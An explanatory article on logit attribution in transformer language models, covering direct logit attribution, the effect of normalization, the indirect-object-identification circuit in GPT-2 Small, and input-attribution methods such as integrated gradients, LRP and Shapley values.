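# Logit attribution: what it explains about a model's prediction and what it misses about the steps across layers

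## What happens inside a language model before it outputs a word?

Logit attribution is a family of methods for explaining a single prediction of a language model. The model gives every word it might output next a raw score, called a logit. Logit attribution divides the score of one chosen word among the things that contributed to it, which may be the words of the prompt or the internal parts of the model. The methods belong to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that finding which inputs matter is different from finding the computation that links those inputs to the output. Researchers disagree about whether logit attribution can find that computation, and their disagreement is hard to follow without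 knowing roughly how a model makes a prediction.

Most current language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. A useful prompt for seeing how one works is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A capable model continues the prompt with "8".

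### From words to the residual stream

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose each of the eleven words in the prompt is one token. The model looks each token up in a table called the embedding matrix, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every entry in the vocabulary. At this stage, the vector for "webs" is the same in every sentence. Older transformers also added a second vector that encoded the token's position. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that most modern ones encode position later, inside the attention step.

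From here on the model keeps one running vector at each of the eleven positions. The vector begins as the token's embedding and changes from layer to layer. It may be a few hundred numbers long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call it the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and build their account of transformers around it. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it without overwriting it, which makes the stream convenient to study. Researchers call these steps "reading from" and "writing to" the stream. Elhage and colleagues compare the stream to a communication channel, because the layers pass information to each other through it and it does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers, unless one of them adds the opposite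 and cancels it.

Each layer of a standard transformer contains several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, also called a feed-forward network. "Component" is a loose term for any part that adds a vector to the residual stream, whether a single head, an MLP block or a whole layer.

Attention heads move information between positions. At the last token, "is", a head first determines where to take information from. It computes a query vector from the stream at "is" and a key vector from the stream at every position so far, then gives more weight to positions whose keys better match the query. The weights add up to one. To determine what information to carry over, the head computes a value vector from each position, averages the values using those weights, passes the average through a matrix and adds the result to the stream at "is".

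An attention head in these models can draw on its own position and earlier ones, but not on later ones. In the example, "animal" comes before "that spins webs", so the stream at "animal" cannot hold anything about webs, however many layers the model has. If this description leads the model to represent a spider, that representation has to form at "spins" or later.

An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. The nonlinear function lets the block respond to a combination of features in a way that no sum of separate responses could reproduce. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation of the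 block as a memory, in which the first matrix holds patterns, the second holds a vector for each pattern, and the block adds each vector in proportion to how strongly its pattern matches.

These parts could handle the prompt in more than one way. In one possible route, heads in early layers carry "animal" and "spins" to the position of "webs", where an MLP block responds to the combination by adding a vector that stands for "spider". A later head copies that vector to the position of "is", another head brings "number of legs" there, and a further MLP block turns the pair into "8".

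### The stream as a sum

Only the stream at the last position feeds the prediction of the next word. Since every component adds to it, its final value in a model with n layers is

h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

Here e is the embedding of "is", a₁ is the sum of the outputs of the attention heads in layer 1 at that position, m₁ is the output of the MLP block in layer 1, and so on. The embedding encodes only the word "is", so any information in h about legs or webs came through attention.

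The formula looks like a plain list of separate contributions, and in one sense it is. But the terms depend on each other. Written out for the first layers, and leaving aside the streams at earlier positions that the heads also draw on:

a₁ = Attention(e)
m₁ = MLP(e + a₁)
a₂ = Attention(e + a₁ + m₁)

An early component therefore affects h both directly, because its output is a term in the sum, and indirectly, because every later component computes its own term partly from that output. Most of the difficulties with logit attribution arise because the sum includes the results of those later computations but does not show what went into them.

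Some recent models have changed this design. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model that widens the residual stream into several parallel streams and mixes them between layers. K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Kimi announced the same year, uses a technique called Attention Residuals. According to *Depth Memory* (2026), this technique replaces the plain sum with one in which each layer applies learned weights to the outputs of earlier layers. In both designs the final state is still a sum, but the weights vary with the prompt, whereas the standard design weights every earlier output equally. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to models with several. The plain sum describes the standard transformer, which most research on logit attribution has studied.

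### From the last vector to a word

Before each block, and once more at the very end, the model normalizes the vector, which means that it brings it to a standard size. This keeps training stable. Many current models use a version called RMSNorm:

norm(h) = g × h / σ(h)

where σ(h) is the root mean square of the entries of h, and g is a list of learned constants, one for each entry. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries first and adds a learned offset at the end. In the usual modern arrangement a block works on a normalized copy, and the running sum in the stream stays as it was.

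Interpretability papers often leave normalization out of their equations. Zhang and colleagues do so to make the additive structure easier to see, and Elhage and colleagues note that most of the operation can be merged into the neighbouring matrices. The exception is σ(h), which depends on the whole vector, so a component that makes h longer also shrinks every other component's contribution to the final result.

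The last matrix is the unembedding. It holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the logit of a token is the dot product of its vector with the normalized stream:

logit(token) = u(token) · norm(h)

The more h points in the direction that belongs to "8", the higher the logit of "8". Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so one more step turns them into probabilities. This step, the softmax, raises the number e ≈ 2.718 to the power of each logit and divides by the total over the whole vocabulary:

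P(token) = exp(logit(token)) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the logit for "8" is 2 higher than the logit for "6", then "8" is about 7.4 times as probable as "6", regardless of the other tokens' logits. The program running the model then uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

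The dot product of a vector with a sum equals the sum of its dot products with each term. So if a researcher fixes σ(h) at its value from the run, the logit of "8" splits exactly into one piece for each term of h. Direct logit attribution credits each component with the piece that comes from its term.

### What changes when a component changes

Another way to test whether a component matters is ablation, which means replacing the component's output during a run and seeing how the prediction changes. The replacement may be zero, an average over many prompts, or the component's output on another prompt. The choice matters because a vector of zeros can leave the stream in a condition that never arises in normal use, while an output from another prompt is at least something the component really produces.

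*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes ablation in terms of causal inference, the theory of how to tell causes from correlations. This theory suits neural networks unusually well because someone with access to a model knows every connection in it and can set any part to any value and run it again, whereas someone studying a disease has to guess at the causal structure. The paper distinguishes three effects that a component can have on the output.

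In an invented example, component A sits in an early layer at the last position, and its own output adds 2 to the logit of "8". A later component, B, adds another 3 because of A's output, and would add nothing without it. A researcher then ablates A by setting its output to zero while keeping the normalization scale fixed.

The total effect is the change in the output when A changes and everything after A can change as a result. In the example, the logit falls by 5.

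*altered A → logit, and altered A → later components → logit*

A's direct effect is the change it causes in the logit without acting through any later component. To measure it, the researcher alters A but holds B's output at its original value, and the logit falls by 2.

*altered A → logit, while later components keep their original outputs*

The indirect effect is the change A causes through later components. If A's own contribution to the logit stays in place but B behaves as if A were gone, the logit falls by 3.

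*altered A → later components → logit, while A's own contribution stays as it was*

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total in this case. They also do in a real transformer if the scale stays fixed, because the logit is then a sum of the components' contributions. If the scale can change, they add up only approximately.

Whether a component can affect the prediction directly also depends on its position. A component at "webs" writes to the stream at "webs", but the prediction comes from the stream at "is", so the component has no direct effect on the next word. All of its influence has to pass through at least one attention head that moves information between positions.

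### Explaining an output and explaining a computation

Someone who asks why the model answered "8" may want to know which parts of the prompt or of the model supported that answer. The explanation is then a list of words or components, each with a number beside it. Or they may want to know how the model arrived at "8". That explanation has to describe the intermediate states and steps, including what the model worked out, in what order, and which part used which result.

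Suppose a prompt describes a spider without naming it and asks how many legs it has. A person will normally think of a spider and then recall how many legs spiders have. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, so it cannot receive a share of the logit as an input word. A list of components with their shares identifies locations in the network but does not show what the vectors there represented, so even a complete and accurate list can leave out "spider". Whether a model goes through a "spider" state at all has to be tested separately, though the Anthropic paper did find one in the middle layers of a Claude model.

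The route matters even when the answer is right. A model could also have learned a direct association between "legs", "webs" and "8", without "spider" as an intermediate step. Both routes would give the same output on this prompt, but they could give different outputs on another, such as one that describes the spider by its venom or asks how many eyes it has. Barez and colleagues make the general point that two models with identical behaviour may carry out very different computations, one sound and the other a brittle shortcut.

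Ferrando and colleagues divide interpretability methods in a similar way. Some locate the inputs or components responsible for a prediction, and others decode the information in the model's internal vectors. Decoding comes closer to showing the steps, but it doesn't fully establish them, because a vector may hold information that no later component uses. Ablation can show that a component was needed, but not what it contributed. If removing an MLP block at "webs" stops the model from answering "8", the block was needed, but it could have written "spider", written something vaguer such as "small creature", or directly raised the score for "8".

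## How is a logit divided among the parts of a model?

Direct logit attribution (DLA) takes one ordinary run of the model, with no ablation and no second prompt, which is much of its appeal.

### A share for each component

With the normalization written out, the logit of a token y is

logit(y) = u(y) · (g × h / σ(h))

The constants in g are the same in every run, so they can move across the dot product and join the unembedding vector. Writing w(y) for g × u(y) gives

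logit(y) = w(y) · h / σ(h)

Replacing h with its sum produces one term for each component. If c is the vector that a component added to the stream at the last position, then

share of c in logit(y) = w(y) · c / σ(h)

The share is large when c is long and points along w(y), negative when c points the other way, and zero when the two are at right angles.

The shares add up only if σ(h) is held at its value from the run. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) makes this assumption explicit, and researchers call it freezing the scale. In models with LayerNorm, the researcher also subtracts the average of each component's vector from its entries, and the learned offset adds to each logit a fixed amount that belongs to no component.

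Researchers can split the sum further, into shares for individual heads and neurons. Most code stacks the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this equals multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding the products. An attention layer's share therefore splits exactly into shares for its heads. An MLP block's share splits into shares for its neurons, plus a constant. The embedding of the last token also gets a share, which can only reflect which words tend to follow that token, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

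### Why researchers attribute a difference

A component that raises every logit equally gets a share in each of them, although only differences between logits affect the probabilities. Researchers therefore usually pick two tokens, the model's answer and a plausible alternative, and attribute the difference between their logits. The two probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels in their ratio:

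P(a) / P(b) = exp(logit(a)) / exp(logit(b))

log(P(a) / P(b)) = logit(a) − logit(b)

The left side of the second line is the log odds of a against b, so the logit difference being divided has a direct meaning in probabilities. The formula for a component's share stays the same, with w(a) − w(b) in place of w(y).

The choice of alternative determines what the shares explain. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for an interpretability library, gives GPT-2 Small an unfinished sentence that mentions John and Mary going to a store and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model assigns a probability of 70% to "Mary", 4.7% to "the" and 4.5% to "John". Subtracting the logit of "John" from that of "Mary" isolates the choice between the two names, so a component that raises all names equally contributes nothing to the difference. If the logit of "the" were subtracted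 instead, that component would contribute, because the shares would also explain why the model predicts a name at all.

Even a well-chosen pair can be biased toward one token. In GPT-2 Small, the final LayerNorm offset alone raises the logit for "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary". The notebook runs every prompt a second time with the other name as the right answer, so that the bias cancels in the average.

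### A worked example

Suppose a small model answers the spider prompt from the previous section. Its final stream at "is" has four terms, the scale σ(h) is 2, and a researcher attributes the difference between the logits of "8" and "6".

| Component | Contribution before scaling | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "is" | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Head A | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Head B | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| MLP block | 1.6 | 0.8 |
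| Total | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Head A did most to favour "8", and head B worked against it.

Head A's share splits further, because the head's output has one term for every position it draws on. If α(t) is the attention weight on position t, v(t) the value vector there, W the head's output matrix and w the difference w("8") − w("6"), then

share of position t through head A = α(t) × (w · W v(t)) / σ(h)

Suppose head A puts a weight of 0.75 on "webs" and 0.25 on "legs", and the rest of the product is 1.8 for "webs" and 0.6 for "legs". Then the position of "webs" contributes 0.75 × 1.8 = 1.35 of the head's 1.5, and the position of "legs" contributes 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15.

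The 1.35 comes from the stream at "webs", which by a middle layer may hold much more than the word itself. If an earlier MLP block has written "spider" there, the table still lists the contribution under "webs". TransformerLens gives the example of a full stop, whose stream may hold a summary of the whole sentence before it. The formula also takes the attention weights as given, so a component that led head A to attend to "webs" rather than "animal" is credited only for what it wrote directly towards "8".

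MLP shares do not split by source token in this way because the block applies a nonlinear function. Dividing the whole logit among the words of the prompt requires other methods, many of which use gradients.

### What freezing the scale costs

The shares should add up to the model's own logit difference, and in practice they do. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, compared the two totals in two models of 3–4 billion parameters and found a mean error of about 0.05 nats (the natural-log unit in which logit differences are measured). They call the decomposition an accounting identity. The check confirms that the researcher has found every term, but the totals would match even if the shares poorly described what each component does.

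One way they can be poor guides shows up in the invented model. Removing head A takes 3.0 out of the sum and also shortens the stream. Suppose the scale falls from 2 to 1.6. The remaining contributions, which total 1.0, now give a logit difference of 1.0 / 1.6 = 0.625, so head A's true direct effect is

2.0 − 0.625 = 1.375

and not 1.5. The frozen scale assumed that the remainder would still be divided by 2 and come to 0.5. In general, with σ for the original scale and σ′ for the scale without c,

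direct effect of c = share of c − (sum of the other contributions before scaling) × (1/σ′ − 1/σ)

For head A the correction is 1.0 × (0.625 − 0.5) = 0.125. Its size depends on the other components, so it need not be small when c's own share is small. Even a component with a share of zero could have a direct effect. If removing it lowered the scale from 2 to 1.6, the difference would rise from 4.0 / 2 = 2.0 to 4.0 / 1.6 = 2.5, so the component's presence lowers the difference by 0.5.

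Real models contain neurons that work roughly like this. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP block of GPT-2 Medium. These neurons have large output weights but move all the logits by about the same amount, so they barely affect any logit difference directly. Replacing any one neuron's output with its average made the model's predictions worse. The same replacement had no effect in a version of the model without normalization, which is good evidence that the neurons acted through the normalization scale.

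The opposite mistake is to credit a component that has no direct effect. This happens when the component's vector points the same way as the rest of the stream. The component makes h longer without turning it, and RMSNorm undoes the change, yet the component still gets a share of the logit in proportion to its length. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in a video classifier with a different, recurrent design but the same kind of additive stream. The part of the readout direction that gives credit for lengthening alone made up 32–44% of it. *READ* replaced the fixed direction with the average gradient of the normalized logit along the path from the stream before a block to the stream after it. A single gradient at the final state would not have been enough, because the median block moved the stream by 24% of its length and the first block by 97%.

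Baroni and colleagues also measured the error in ordinary DLA. They ran GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. For every attention head, they computed its share of the correct next token's logit and its true direct effect, which they found by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalizing again. The average gap between the two was 49% of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30–66%. In the invented model, the gap for head A was only 9%.

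The 49% figure is for the logit of a single token and pools all heads, most of which have little effect on any given prediction. Part of the rescaling error is the same for both tokens in a pair and cancels when one logit is subtracted from the other, so the error for the leading heads may well be smaller in a well-chosen comparison. But a researcher who ranks heads by small differences in share still has reason to worry about this error.

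The same team then removed the normalization by replacing σ with a fixed average, one normalization step at a time. They fine-tuned the model between steps so that it could adjust. The resulting model predicts text slightly worse than a copy fine-tuned with its normalization intact (a loss of 3.08 against 3.01), but its DLA error is exactly 0%. The copy's error was 58%, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the improvement.

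This repairs the direct effect and nothing else. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes the part of the logits that comes from a head's output a and everything after it as

W_U a + W_U R(a)

where W_U is the unembedding and R(a) is what the later blocks compute. DLA measures the first term. A fixed scale makes that measurement exact, but whatever later blocks did because of a remains in the second term, under their names. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, a fast gradient-based estimate of what happens when a researcher patches an activation and the later layers respond. On 480 prompts it was no more accurate without normalization than with it, and they suspect the model's other nonlinear steps.

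### The heads that complete "John gave a bottle of milk to"

DLA works best where a model copies its answer from the prompt. The classic case is indirect object identification, the task behind the milk prompt. A sentence names two people, repeats one of them, and should end with the other. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 Small does this. Across 100,000 such prompts, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases. Researchers still use the task as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model. The two percentages are compatible if the model sometimes gives a word like "the" a higher logit than either name.

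DLA quickly narrows down which of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads to examine. When TransformerLens applied it to eight prompts, almost all of the logit difference between the right and wrong names came from attention layers, and very little came from MLP blocks. Layer 9 (counting from zero) contributed most, while layers 10 and 11 lowered the difference. Within layer 9, heads 6 and 9 (written 9.6 and 9.9, also counting from zero) strongly raised the difference. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 strongly lowered it, and 10.7 alone multiplied the odds of the wrong name over the right one by about seven.

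Wang and colleagues had found the same four heads by path patching, which changes a head's output along selected routes only. They also found a third head that favours the right name, 10.0. To check what the heads wrote, they projected the outputs onto the unembedding, without the normalization scale. The three positive heads, which they called name movers, put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name, and the more they attended to a name, the more they wrote in its direction. These heads also copied names in general. When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The two negative heads attend to names in the same way but write the reverse. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads hedge the prediction, so that the model's loss is smaller when it is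 wrong.

For this last step, then, a one-run calculation and a careful causal experiment agree. But the name movers only copy what they attend to, and most of the task lies in getting them to attend to "Mary" and not "John". That takes heads with small direct shares or none:

- **Duplicate-token heads** act at the second "John". They attend to the first one and signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads reach the same result by another route, with help from previous-token heads near the first "John".
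- **S-inhibition heads** (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; S stands for the subject, "John") act at the final "to". They pick up the signal from the second "John" and change the queries of the name movers, which then give less attention to "John".

The heads in the first group write to the streams of earlier tokens, so their share of the logit is exactly zero. The S-inhibition heads do write to the last position and could have had large shares, but they act by changing where other heads attend. Wang and colleagues found both groups by tracing backwards from the name movers with path patching. When they ablated the name movers, they found eight more heads that took over the same function. The full circuit has 26 heads.

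MLP blocks also look less important than they are. Their direct shares in this task are tiny, and the model can still do the task after the ablation of any single MLP block except the first. But when Wang and colleagues ablated all the MLP blocks after the first together, the model could no longer do the task.

Knowing the earlier steps made a prediction possible. If the model picks the name that has not occurred twice, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" instead had no such effect. Even an accurate list of name movers and their shares would not have given a reason to run this test.

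Their account was also incomplete. The model kept 87% of its logit difference when everything outside the circuit was ablated, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model very differently.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) warns that projecting a component directly onto the vocabulary can mislead. If an MLP block affects the answer mainly through a later head, the researcher should first multiply the block's output by that head's value and output matrices, and then by the unembedding. Without this step, the projection describes a side effect. The paper criticizes many studies for accepting such readings because the resulting words looked sensible.

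Gao and Gao found a similar split in a newer and larger model, Qwen3-4B. Their prompts contain a dozen sentences labelled with invented words such as "foo" and "bar", and the model has to label one more. On average, the right label led by 0.68 nats. Measured by logit attribution, attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66 nats, almost the whole lead, while layers 21–29 added 0.14 and the late MLP blocks took away 0.11.

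Yet the heads that look up the right label, which Gao and Gao call readers, are in layers 21–29. When they copied the outputs of twenty readers from a run on a matched prompt with a different answer margin, this transferred 60% of the difference between the two runs. Only about a third of that effect reached the logits directly. The rest passed through later heads and MLP blocks, so DLA attributes it to them. No head contributed more than 0.2 nats directly, so none stood out as head 9.9 did.

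### Which instruction does the model follow?

Recent work often uses DLA to compare groups of components or stretches of text, without trying to explain a whole circuit. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. When the model obeyed, MLP blocks contributed 9.7 to the forbidden word's logit and attention contributed −1.2. When it disobeyed, the figures were 12.4 and −0.8. The logit is higher in the failures almost by definition, but the split shows that most of the increase, 2.7 out of 3.1, comes from the MLP blocks.

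Splitting a logit by source token can also be used to compare conflicting instructions. A chatbot is supposed to follow the developer's system prompt when it conflicts with the user's messages. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, pairs of incompatible instructions and added up the direct shares of each instruction's tokens over all heads and layers for the first word of the answer. The system instruction's share was at least as large as the user's in only 6.5% of prompts. When both instructions came from the user and one claimed the backing of a majority, that instruction's share was at least as large as the other's in 71% of prompts.

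These figures fit the model's known tendency to ignore system prompts, but the first word of an answer is weak evidence for some of the comparisons. It is a much better indicator of whether the answer will be in French than of whether it will run to ten sentences. Zeng also divides each share by the sum of the two shares, which reverses their order whenever the sum is negative.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this measurement to change a model's behaviour, with a method called V-Steer. After the model has read the prompt, V-Steer computes how much each head draws from the system instruction and from the conflicting user instruction. In heads where the user instruction's share is larger by more than a small margin, it multiplies the stored value vectors of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the user instruction by 0.25. The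 head's output is linear in its value vectors, so with the attention weights unchanged, each instruction's direct share changes by the same factor. On one set of conflicts, V-Steer raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction from 6.8% to 83.5%.

The shares also helped explain the failure of a simpler remedy, adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt. The addition barely changed the pattern of heads that favoured the user, and compliance in these tests never rose above 32%.

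It is less clear how much of V-Steer's success is due to attribution. Editing the values also changes what later layers receive, so better behaviour does not prove that the edits worked through the direct shares of the logit. When Zeng and colleagues edited every head instead of only the selected ones, compliance on the same test was slightly higher, at 83.9%. Editing only the selected heads did make breakdowns into repetitive text rarer, at 0.02% of outputs instead of 0.29%.

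## What does attribution to the input words show?

Direct logit attribution can trace part of a head's share to the position of "webs", but by that layer the vector there may hold information from several earlier words. Input attribution instead gives each token in the prompt a number for how much it contributed to the chosen logit, and researchers often display these numbers by colouring the text. The numbers depend heavily on the method, because "contributed" can mean several things in a model where words interact.

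### Following the gradient

The gradient of a logit is the rate at which it would change if each number in a token's embedding changed slightly and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. The simplest way to turn this into a share is gradient × input:

share of token t = e(t) · ∂logit/∂e(t)

where e(t) is the token's embedding. In a linear model, this is exactly what the logit would lose if the embedding dropped to zero. The method therefore has an implicit baseline of all zeros, and it assumes that the slope at the actual prompt stays the same all the way down to that baseline.

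The assumption fails wherever the model's response levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

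Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

share of i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. For text, i is one number in a token's embedding, and the token's share is the sum of the shares of all those numbers. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x a share of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

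The shares add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. By the chain rule, F changes along the path at a rate equal to the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ over all i. Integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the sum of the shares, and by the fundamental theorem of calculus it also gives F(x) − F(x′). In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

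The baseline is harder to justify for text than for images, where a black picture is a natural choice. Sundararajan and colleagues used all-zero embeddings and acknowledged that these do not correspond to any valid text. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so a zero embedding can stand for a word with no importance. They also argued that only the straight path from the baseline to the input satisfies their axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give other sets of axioms that do identify the method uniquely.

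### Passing credit back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced for image classifiers, starts with the output score and distributes it backward one layer at a time. In a linear layer, each input gets a share in proportion to what it added to the result. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the shares at the input layer should add up to the logit.

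Attention needs a special rule because it multiplies weights by values, and the credit could go to either factor. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions. CP-LRP holds the attention weights fixed and passes all the credit to the values. AttnLRP splits the credit equally between the values and the weights, then passes the weights' half on to the queries and keys. The choice would matter in the milk prompt, where the second "John" influences GPT-2 Small largely by changing where the name movers attend, an effect that gets no credit when the attention weights are held fixed.

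The credit LRP assigns to each input also depends on how a network arranges its calculation, even when the function is the same. You et al. use the product x₁x₂x₃, with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and x₃ = 4, and split the credit equally at each multiplication. If the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, x₃ gets 12 of the 24 and the other two get 6 each. If it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, x₁ gets the 12.

### Removing words

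A more direct approach, called leave-one-out, is to delete one word, run the model again and see how far the logit falls. It can miss words that duplicate each other. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "boring", removing only one of them may change the logit very little.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by adding the words one at a time, in every possible order:

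share of i = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

S is the set of words that come before i in a given order, and v(S) is the model's output when only the words in S are present. These shares are also complete, but they take a lot of computation. Even the eleven words of the spider prompt have about 40 million orders and 2,048 subsets, so longer prompts require sampling.

Researchers also have to choose what to give the model in place of an absent word. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish replacing it with a reference value from averaging over replacements that are likely given the remaining words. With "webs" still in the prompt, the second procedure would usually put "spins" back, so "spins" would seem to matter little. The words of a sentence depend on each other, and the two procedures agree only when the features are independent.

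The product example makes it possible to compare all the methods. The baseline is zero throughout.

| Method | What it holds fixed | What it compares with | Shares of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | The slope at the actual input | Zero, implicitly | 24, 24, 24 |
| Integrated gradients | The path; the model recomputes everything along it | A chosen baseline input | 8, 8, 8 |
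| LRP | Activations from the run, and in CP-LRP the attention weights | Zero at each layer, implicitly | 6, 6, 12 or 12, 6, 6 |
| Shapley values | The rule for replacing absent words | The input with every word replaced | 8, 8, 8 |
| Leave-one-out | All the other words | The input without one word | 24, 24, 24 |

Every row is correct by its own definition, even where the shares add up to 72. Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here but not in general. They differ, for example, on min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients credits x₁ with the entire output of 1, while Shapley values give each number ½. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

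### Why "spider" cannot appear

If "legs" and "webs" get large shares in the spider prompt, that is evidence that the score for "8" depended on those words, compared with whatever the method put in their place. Such evidence can be useful. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, and found that it treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

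The word "spider" is not in the prompt, so it gets no share of the attribution. A person who sees "legs" and "webs" highlighted will probably think of a spider, but that person is supplying the missing step. A more accurate method would give better scores, but it would still score only the same eleven words.

Another limitation of integrated gradients, which its inventors regarded as a virtue, is that it depends only on the function from inputs to outputs. Two networks that compute the same function therefore always get the same shares, even if one forms a "spider" state and the other does not. The same is true of Shapley values. LRP can give different shares to two such networks, but a reader cannot tell from the numbers 6, 6 and 12 what the network stored after its first multiplication. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that they had not addressed "the logic employed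 by the network".

### How well do the methods find important words?

Researchers usually test an input attribution by removing the words it ranks highest. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, did this for a family of methods that measure how sensitive some aspect of the output is to small changes in each token. The score is

influence of token t = ‖vᵀJₜ‖

where Jₜ is the matrix of derivatives of the model's final normalized vector with respect to the token's embedding, and v is a direction that selects what to explain. If v is the unembedding vector of a word, the score is the length of that logit's gradient. The Fisher Scope instead uses the direction in which a small change would most alter the whole probability distribution, and the Temperature Scope uses the direction of the final vector itself, which controls how confident the prediction is. The scores have no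 sign and do not add up to the logit.

Liu and colleagues tested six models of 1–4 billion parameters on two datasets, one of passages with a missing last word and one of German–English translations. They replaced the highest-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured the fall in the log-probability of the right word. In 10 of the 12 model–dataset combinations, the best Scope did significantly better than both gradient × input and integrated gradients, though often by a small margin. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the first dataset, the fall was 1.32 for the Fisher Scope, 1.28 for gradient × input and 0.26 for random tokens.

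The Scopes that scored best did not use the identity of the correct word. Liu and colleagues conclude that the tokens that move the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on. That is useful when there are several good continuations. But because a method can score best without using the word it is meant to explain, the test is poor evidence about why the model chose that word over another.

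In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) send the unembedding vector of the answer backwards through the network and take its dot product with each input embedding. They hold the activations at their values from the run, but give half the weight to the paths that set the attention weights and the MLP gates, which control how much each neuron passes on. They score each method by the probability of the right answer when only the top-ranked tokens remain, minus its probability when those tokens are removed, summed over different cut-offs. On film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, their method scored 30.2 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, against 11.1 for integrated gradients. On questions about a passage, it scored 74.8, and averaging the attention weights did nearly as well, at 72.4.

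In the same study, gradient × input was hardly better than a random ranking on factual sentences (8.7 against 8.6) and did worse than integrated gradients on all three datasets. But it matched or beat integrated gradients in nearly all of the tests by Liu and colleagues. A method's rank on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of its rank on another. Both studies also replace words with zero vectors, which may disrupt a model's output in ways that have little to do with the missing words. Jantsch and colleagues' shares also do not fully account for the logit. On 200 factual prompts, the normalized gap between their total and the logit was 0.73, where zero would be a perfect match. Gradient × input was further off, at 1.01.

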